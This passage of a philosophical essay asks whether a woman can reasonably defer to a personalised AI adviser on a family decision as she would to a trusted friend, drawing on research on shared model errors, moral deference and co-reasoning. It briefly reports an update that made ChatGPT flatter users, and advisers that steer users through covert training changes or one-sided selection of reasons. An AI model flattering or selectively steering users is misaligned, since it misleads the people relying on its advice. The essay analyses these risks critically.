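Other evidence suggests that models differ more than this, or that their similarity matters less. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that companies' models differed systematically in how they weighed values such as care, loyalty and authority. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that answers to the same request look alike partly because they share a topic. By the original paper's threshold, 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still counted as convergent. The critique leaves open whether the remaining similarity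 is real.

Models that influence people in similar ways may not make their opinions more alike, at least not quickly. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, had over 4,000 Americans discuss an issue with one of six models. The models influenced people in quite similar ways, but the spread of opinion didn't shrink.

### Whether a personal model removes the lean

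A defender could say that all this concerns models that know nothing about the user, whereas Maya's adviser has a model of her values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested how much a model of a person's values helps. They took the value profiles of 152 Americans, each based on a 57-item questionnaire, and had a small language model advise these people on dilemmas. They scored how well the values expressed in the advice matched each person's order of priorities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

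The score was 0.13 without any information about the person. Adding age, gender, ethnicity and politics left it at 0.13, but giving the model the whole profile raised it to 0.29. The best method, which reached 0.52, picked out the two values that mattered most to the person in that dilemma, named them in the prompt, and used small add-ons trained to express them.

A personal model can make advice differ between people, but it doesn't serve them all equally. With the best method, scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on which value a person ranked highest. The model did worst with people who cared most about values such as power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that its default training favours caring and caution, and that personal information only partly overcomes this. They measured the values expressed in the advice and didn't try to predict anyone's choices.

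This leaning seems opposite to the one Chen and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and tests, and a model could write warmly about duty and still choose "go" when forced to pick. Together, the studies give reason to suspect that models share a leaning, but Maya can't tell from them which way to correct her own adviser's verdict.

More examples of a person's choices may not remove the lean either. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models given a person's earlier decisions about who should receive a kidney predicted that person's other decisions little or no better than they did without them. A simple statistical model fitted to the same 20 or so examples did much better, reaching 82% in one version of the test. The examples therefore contained useful information about the person that the language models did not use.

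### Control over training

If Ruth changes her mind about ageing parents, she does so over months, and five people hear about it. A company can change overnight the advice that all its users receive, as OpenAI did by accident when an update caused ChatGPT to flatter people. A smaller change would be harder to notice. Suppose 12 million people ask for personal advice in a week and an update changes 2% of the answers. Then 240,000 people get different advice, and each sees only her own answer, which looks reasonable.

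Whoever controls the training therefore has an influence that no friend has. A government worried about the cost of care homes might want more daughters to stay at home, and a company that sells relocation services might want more of them to move. The people in charge might also mean well and believe that families matter more than careers. Newspapers and churches have long influenced millions of people too, but critics can read what a newspaper prints, and they can't read the verdicts an AI gives to a million people in private.

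A value profile adds to this power. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice matched to a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, so the same profile could help someone who wants to steer that person. They suggest telling users when a system has tailored its content to their values. That would help Maya little, because she already knows that her adviser tailors its verdicts to her and wants it to.

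To limit the damage, auditors could check each new version for bias before its release, and the company could give it to a small share of users first while keeping the old one available. These safeguards would make sudden or hidden changes harder. But someone would still have to decide how the adviser should weigh a career against a parent when the evidence about a user is balanced, and that decision would affect millions of people, while Ruth's affects five.

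### Maya's reasons and society's

Most of this gives Maya no reason to prefer Ruth. In the first example, the model is wrong 20% of the time and Ruth 30%. If the model misleads Maya, her mistake is usually no worse for being shared with many others. As one user in a million, she also adds almost nothing to the problem. Like the firms in the hiring model, each person may have good reason to use the adviser even if everyone would be better off with more variety. Companies and regulators are better placed than Maya to fix that.

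But widespread use can also make Maya's own position worse. Suppose she asks the adviser, which is wrong 20% of the time, and Ruth and her aunt, who are each wrong 30% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If all three say "go", the chance that they are wrong is about 4%, assuming that "go" and "stay" were equally likely to be right beforehand. But if Ruth and her aunt each asked the same adviser and are repeating its answer, the chance that all three are wrong is 20%. Maya should ask them how they reached their views before she counts those views as second opinions.

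Who controls the adviser's training also matters to her directly. If someone has trained the adviser to favour "go", she has reason to doubt the verdict it gives her, however many other people use it.

### Friends share errors too

A defender can object that the million independent friends don't exist. Most of Maya's friends grew up in the same country and read the same things as she did, and they may share a view of what daughters owe their fathers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. He found a much higher average, 0.77, between the errors of three companies' models. But human forecasters' biases across five topics closely resembled the models' biases even before ChatGPT existed. Five topics are too few to prove much, but the resemblance suggests that the models learned some of their errors from people.

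This objection is right about independence, which matters to the example. If friends' errors had a correlation of 0.2 across the whole million, the number of people with a wrong answer would typically vary by about 200,000 either side of 300,000. The model's total varies by about 400,000 around its average. But if the million people lived in separate communities of 1,000, and friends shared errors only within their own community, the total would typically vary by only about 6,500, because different communities would make different mistakes. Real societies fall in between. A single adviser used in all of them could remove differences that now protect people, even if no community is wiser than the adviser.

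Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters after ChatGPT's release. But these forecasters were skilled and did better than the models, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Scale makes errors easier to find

A company can examine its model's advice, find a fault and correct it for everyone, which nobody can do with the advice of a million separate friends. Anthropic, for instance, has reduced flattery in Claude's relationship guidance. Outsiders can do some of this work too. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes how groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluator METR studied about 250,000 conversations, with limits on what the company could ask them to change.

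This is an advantage over friends, but it depends on researchers recognising the error. A researcher can often see flattery in a transcript, but she can't tell from it that Maya would have endorsed staying. Companies also use AI models to check other models, and Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge tends to overrate less accurate models because it shares some of their mistakes. A bias that all current models share could therefore go unnoticed. Tests with invented users can reveal some of it, but a correction may come too late for people who have already moved abroad.

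### People without a Ruth

Comparing the AI adviser with a good friend leaves out people who have no such friend. AI Business Insights' *People are confiding in Claude* reports Anthropic research which found that some people turn to AI because human support is unavailable, expensive or carries a stigma. Someone who would otherwise toss a coin between two options would go from being wrong 50% of the time to 20% by using the model in the example. Maya gains less because her friend Ruth is wrong only 30% of the time, and a woman whose friend is wrong 10% of the time would do worse by switching to the model.

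This is the strongest reply, because worries about what would be lost if everyone stopped asking their friends don't apply to people who have no friends to ask. If society tried to keep advice varied by discouraging everyone from using an AI adviser, these people would suffer much of the harm.

People without close friends would be the least protected when the adviser was wrong. A woman with no close friends may have nobody to argue with its advice or notice that she has begun to talk differently about her father. The adviser may also know least about lives like hers. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on the diversity of models' output, reports that the models' values tend to match those of Western, educated and rich societies. The adviser might work well for a lonely person in such a society but not for a lonely immigrant whose family expects something different.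 A company that claims to help people without friends should measure its adviser's accuracy for them separately.

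## Deferring to a prediction or weighing its reasons

Suppose an adviser tells Maya that she would endorse going. She could accept the post that evening because the adviser said so. She could treat the prediction as evidence and weigh it alongside her own view. Or she could set the prediction aside and consider only the reasons given for it, such as the long visits home that the post allows. Which of these she does affects how much it matters that an AI adviser lacks some of the grounds Maya has for trusting Ruth.

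### From verdict to prompt

If Maya takes the verdict as final, she needs an adviser with nearly all the qualities that make Ruth trustworthy. She won't check for mistakes or allow for bias, so the adviser has to know her well, have very little bias and have some reason to be honest. If the verdict is wrong, she will find out only by living with the result, so she also needs someone who will take responsibility for it. And if hearing the verdict can persuade her to accept it, even her later agreement won't show that it was right.

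Using the verdict as evidence is less risky than treating it as final. Suppose that Maya, after thinking alone, is 85% sure she would endorse staying, and that the adviser is right 80% of the time whichever answer is correct. If the verdict is "go", the chance that it is right is (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20), or about 41%. Her confidence that she would endorse staying should fall from 85% to about 59%, so she should still stay, whereas treating the verdict as final would lead her to go.

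An adviser can be useful in this way without being very reliable, but Maya has to know roughly how reliable it is and in which direction it is biased. She learns this about Ruth from shared history and reciprocity, but for an AI adviser she would need the tests and audits that could replace them. Her 85% must also be independent of the adviser. If three years of conversations with it helped to produce that figure, she is partly counting the same source twice.

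Maya needs the least from an adviser that only prompts her to think. It might ask whether she regretted the conference because she was away or because her mother was dying. She can answer that herself, and the question is a good one whether or not the adviser cares about her. Landes and colleagues give the example of a friend who tells you not to buy a mountain bike, reminding you that you only want to ride five flat, paved miles to work. You wouldn't defer to him about your own taste in bikes, but you can see for yourself that he is right, as you could if someone you distrust had made the same point.

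Of the five grounds, only limited influence clearly still matters when Maya weighs the adviser's reasons herself, because an adviser that talks to her every day can affect which considerations she thinks about. But showing that she may use the adviser this way doesn't save the close-friend argument, which concludes that she may reasonably *defer*. It also doesn't give Maya the help she wanted, because she asked for a verdict after she had stopped trusting her own judgment, and weighing reasons requires her to use it.

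### The objection to moral deference

Many philosophers think Maya should use her own judgment anyway, at least on moral questions. In their standard example, which Sliwa retells, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a trustworthy friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Alison Hills, who introduced the case, finds this unacceptable. *A plea for moral deference* notes that Sarah McGrath has called this kind of deference "off-putting" and David Enoch has called it "fishy".

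In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills allows that Eleanor may come to know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding. If she grasped why it is wrong, she could explain it in her own words and work out what follows when the details change. Maya would have the same problem if she accepted "stay" without the reasons for it. If the firm then offered her one year abroad instead of three, she wouldn't know whether the verdict still applied, because she wouldn't know whether it depended on the length of the absence, her father's falls or something else.

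Deference may also affect the moral worth of Maya's action. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and McGrath both argue that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. A daughter who stays because an adviser told her to may do the right thing without responding to what makes it right, and her father might mind that.

McGrath also asked why moral deference seems odd. People readily take a chemist's word about chemistry. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know them better than others, and taking their word should be just as natural. She concentrated on "pure" cases, where the adviser knows no relevant non-moral fact that the other person doesn't. Eleanor's case would be less strange if her friend had worked in a slaughterhouse and told her what happens there. Ruth's advice is seldom pure, because much of it rests on things about Maya that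 Ruth remembers and Maya has forgotten.

Sliwa defends moral testimony as an ordinary practice. People regularly ask friends for moral advice, often because they suspect that self-interest or strong feeling is distorting their own view, and nobody thinks less of them for it. Maya, who wants to go in the morning and is ashamed of wanting to by evening, is a good example.

Enoch goes further and argues that deference can be required. If I might wrong someone, I should reduce the risk, and if a friend judges such matters better than I do, I can reduce it by deferring to her. If I insisted on working things out alone, other people would bear the risk for the sake of my moral development. One of his examples resembles Maya's situation. He tends to support his country's wars when they begin and change his mind later, while a friend opposes them from the start. When the next war begins, he has reason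 to adopt his friend's view, because he will probably come to hold it himself after more thought.

Hills can reply that understanding is worth some risk, but Maya needn't choose between seeking understanding and accepting a verdict. The philosophy blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) argues that testimony's failure to provide understanding may show that relying on it is less than ideal, but not that we would do better to disregard it. Maya has to answer the firm within two weeks, so she could accept a verdict and then keep thinking about why it might be right. The sensible part of Hills's view is that Maya shouldn't stop at the verdict.

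### Deferring about oneself

Eleanor asks what is morally wrong, whereas Maya asks what she herself would endorse, which is a question about her own psychology. Accepting a psychologist's prediction doesn't seem fishy, so a defender of the AI adviser might say that the debate about moral deference doesn't apply to Maya.

I don't think Maya can escape it so easily.

Maya wants the prediction so that she can act on it, and her action affects her father. If she treats the prediction as final, she will stay or go without understanding why. If the anti-realist is right, a prediction of what she would endorse is also a judgment about what is right for her. Only a realist can separate the question of what she would endorse from the question of what is right for her, and even a realist should worry if she lets the prediction settle both.

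It may also be odd to predict a choice that is Maya's to make. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that a personalised language model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Ruth Chang has argued that some choices are hard because neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. On her view, a person facing such a choice can make one option right for themselves by committing to it. If Maya's choice is like that, an adviser may have nothing to predict until she commits.

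Both objections apply to Ruth as much as to the AI adviser. Eleanor, after all, defers to a trustworthy friend. If Ruth says "you'd endorse staying" and gives no reasons, Maya understands no more than if the AI had told her, and Ruth is no better able to predict a commitment Maya hasn't made. The debate therefore gives a reason to doubt premise 1 of the close-friend argument, that it can be reasonable to defer to a friend, but it doesn't distinguish the friend from the AI.

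Landes and colleagues argue that deferring to a language model is especially inappropriate because it produces its advice from statistical patterns in language, with no commitment to truth. But this objection concerns the model's reliability and motives, which the grounds of trust already cover. Eleanor's way of forming beliefs would be no better if the person she asked were sincere.

Deferring to an AI may differ from deferring to a friend more in amount than in kind. Maya asks Ruth for a verdict a few times a year, but she could ask an AI adviser several times a day because it is always available. A person loses little understanding by deferring once about a job, but might get out of practice at judging quarrels, promises and favours by deferring about every one.

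### Lang's lapsed vegetarian

If Maya is to reason with an AI adviser and not just obey it, the adviser must know what to do when she disagrees with its model of her. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem.

He imagines an adviser that builds two models of its user. One represents her as she is, and the other represents the person she wants to be. Its advice aims to bring her closer to the second. (This is not quite reflective endorsement, since a person might think carefully about what she wants to be and give it up.) The user is staying with a generous host who offers her a meat dish, and she asks the adviser whether to eat it. It reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian. She answers that this doesn't describe her. Assuming they have understood each other, there are three possible explanations:

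- The adviser's model is faulty, and she never had this aim.
- The model was accurate, but her values have since changed.
- The model is still accurate, and she is denying it through weakness of will or because she doesn't know herself well.

The adviser should correct its model in the first two cases but not in the third. If it always keeps to the values she started with, which Lang calls dropping anchor, it will miss real changes. If it always accepts what she says now, which he calls chasing the horizon, it will help her make excuses. Her wording gives some guidance, since "I never wanted that" suggests a faulty model and "I no longer want that" suggests a change. But a person making excuses can say either, and may believe it.

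Lang's remedy is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. The adviser questions the user rather than overruling her or simply agreeing with her. It asks what she was thinking and feeling when it gave its advice, what seems wrong with her old view, and whether she has lived up to her ideals before when they felt too demanding. The user has to prove that her values have really changed, not that eating meat is acceptable, and she has more to prove if the change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated. If the answer remains unclear, the adviser doesn't change its models until it learns more.

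He suggests that feeling she has betrayed herself is a sign of weakness of will, and that feeling estranged from her old ideal is a sign of a real change. Neither sign is conclusive. Huckleberry Finn, for example, feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because he has been taught that it is wrong, but he is right to help.

Maya, for example, has told her adviser for three years that she wants to be the kind of daughter who stays close. Two days after the firm's offer, she writes that she no longer sees why it has to be her. The change is sudden and convenient, so it seems right for the adviser to press her on it, and much better than flattering her. But the offer might have made her admit something she had believed for years, in which case the same burden of proof would delay an overdue correction.

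A more serious weakness is that slow changes face little scrutiny. Lang points out that people's values sometimes shift so gradually that they don't notice. An adviser that influences Maya through daily conversation would change her values this way. Each change would look minor and well motivated, and the adviser would add it to its model of her. A rule that is strict about abrupt changes protects her from acting on a bad evening's mood, but not from the adviser's gradual influence. Comparing her present values with those of a year ago, as well as with last week's, would help.

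### How Ruth would handle it

If Maya had been a vegetarian for years and then said over dinner that she had never cared much about it, Ruth would probably ask Lang's questions in a shorter form, such as "Since when?", which covers much of co-reasoning.

Ruth also has evidence that the adviser lacks. She was there when Maya gave up meat, and she can see whether Maya enjoys the lamb or pushes it round the plate. Lang admits that his adviser can't see the user's life outside the conversation and has to rely heavily on what she tells it. If she is deceiving herself, it should doubt what she says. Lang's design also allows for behavioural data, and a record of restaurant orders would show that Maya had been eating meat for a month, but not whether she was ashamed.

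Old friends also often hold on to an outdated view of a person. Ruth may go on treating Maya as the devoted daughter she knew eight years ago, and some people find it easier to change among strangers for this reason. Other friends let an obvious excuse pass because they don't want to spoil the evening. An AI adviser could do better in both respects if its developers trained it to question Maya and to accept a good answer. It would also have to tell her the real reasons for its scepticism, as Lang requires, but present systems can't be relied on to do this.

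### What people do with moral advice

Co-reasoning works only if the user really weighs the reasons. Several experiments suggest that people often don't.

In their experiment about pushing a stranger off a bridge, Krügel and colleagues gave some people only a recommendation and others a recommendation with a short argument. The argument did not make people more willing to accept the advice, whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from a moral adviser. In the published version, *Justification optional*, the researchers suggest that advice may appeal to people as an easy way out of a dilemma. Maya, who is sick of going over her question, would recognise that temptation.

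Landes and colleagues tested the same thing with everyday dilemmas and looked more closely at what was persuading people. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. The researchers first checked whether people were responding to the adviser's record. They had 490 people ask their own questions to "AdviceAI", a language model instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and to keep three kinds of potted plant. People rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the helpful version. Both versions then gave the same prewritten advice about the laptop or a similar dilemma. The researchers found no sign that this advice persuaded people less when it came from the useless version.

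That result could mean people were judging the reasons on their merits, so the researchers varied the reasons in a further study with 663 people. In the laptop dilemma, everyone received advice to take the higher price. Some people got sensible reasons, such as what the extra money could pay for. Others got a neutral restatement of the situation instead of reasons. A third group read that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the sale.

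The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, and the absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way. Judging from the combined average, the good reasons seem to have moved people about 10 points, but the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish this from the effect of giving no reasons. They conclude that people defer to advice if it seems good enough and contains no obvious nonsense. People who received good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, though their answers didn't detectably change more. So Maya can't be sure she is weighing reasons just because she feels that she is.

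The evidence for deference is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The bare recommendation was to sell the laptop "for more money", which already contains the main reason for selling it. In the bridge dilemma, everyone can see that five lives are more than one. Participants in both experiments may have responded to reasons they could supply themselves, in which case spelling them out would add little. Failing to detect a three-point difference also doesn't show that there is no difference. Still, both experiments make it hard to assume that an adviser will get people to think just by attaching an argument to its verdict.

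When people choose an adviser, they seem to care about its reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated agreement on a decision from agreement on the reasons for it. They had 121 people in the US and UK fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option but argued from the competing value. The third recommended the opposite option but argued from the person's own values. For example, the third adviser might tell someone who puts friendship first to skip a friend's birthday party, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

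When people were asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision, they chose the one that matched their values but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that matched both 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative view, provided that it starts from what they care about. If so, this is encouraging for co-reasoning, because such an adviser gives its user something to think about.

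The result may instead come from how Park and colleagues measured preferences. They inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire and didn't check it against what the person would choose. Someone who scores slightly higher on friendship than on achievement may still want to stay home and prepare for work. The adviser that seemed to contradict her would then have agreed with her, and she may have chosen it for that reason.

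The preference also disappeared when people considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what they would say. People could refuse all three advisers, and did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. The consulting and acting tasks used the same six situations, but the drafting tasks used others. All the choices were hypothetical. Still, people seem to want more assurance when they will have less chance to check, as one would expect if the grounds of trust matter most for a final verdict.

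### When the adviser chooses the reasons

An obvious objection is that weighing reasons is no protection if the adviser also supplies them. Suppose ten equally important considerations bear on Maya's choice, six for staying and four for going. Her adviser mentions all four for going but only two for staying. Everything it says is true. Maya weighs these six points carefully, without deferring to anyone, and reaches the wrong answer.

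The AI could sway Maya by leaving things out without intending to, since a slight bias in its training would be enough. Framing can have the same effect even when nothing is left out. "Your father manages well with help" and "your father can no longer manage alone" may describe the same week. An AI can also produce so many well-worded points that Maya would struggle to think of what was missing.

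Lang discusses the related worry that a user may accept a false claim about herself and then change to fit it. He answers that no adviser can help without having some influence, and that developers can make advice cautious by default and word factual claims neutrally. He expects the risk to be greatest for impressionable and isolated people, and lower for those whose communities can counterbalance the adviser. This answer relies on someone other than the adviser to check its influence.

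Ruth could be that person. In the example, suppose she mentions four considerations in favour of staying, one of which the adviser had already raised. Maya now has five reasons to stay and four to go. Ruth was even more one-sided than the AI, because she leans towards staying, but that did no harm here. Two advisers who lean in opposite directions may cover more of the considerations between them than two balanced advisers who think alike. (Real considerations aren't equally important, so Maya shouldn't decide by counting them. An AI could easily think of twenty more.)

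A second opinion from the same AI would help less. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026), Wharton professor Christian Terwiesch suggests asking an AI how a liberal, a conservative or the pope would approach a dilemma. Maya could ask her AI adviser to argue for staying and then for going, each time from her own values. This is worth doing and would probably have produced some of the four missing considerations. But because the same model would write both arguments, both would lack anything it doesn't know about her or habitually overlooks.

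Another company's AI is somewhat more independent, although different models share many of their mistakes. It also has to rely on Maya's account. If she describes her visits as a "caregiving load", a phrase she picked up from her first adviser, the second will treat them as a burden too. Ruth has been to the Sunday lunches. She is useful as a check more because she has seen Maya's life for herself than because she is human.

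To get the benefit, Maya should ask Ruth before telling her what the AI said, and ask for considerations before a verdict. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely once they agreed with its conclusion, and Ruth could make the same mistake with a verdict she liked. Maya could also ask the AI to hold back its verdict until she has thought about the considerations it raises.

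Ruth and the AI may still disagree, and having two advisers won't tell Maya which of them is right. But she can often find out what they disagree about. If they disagree about how often her father needs help, she can ask the neighbours or his doctor. If they disagree about whether she regretted being away or regretted missing her mother's last days, only she can answer, and two weeks is long enough to think about it.
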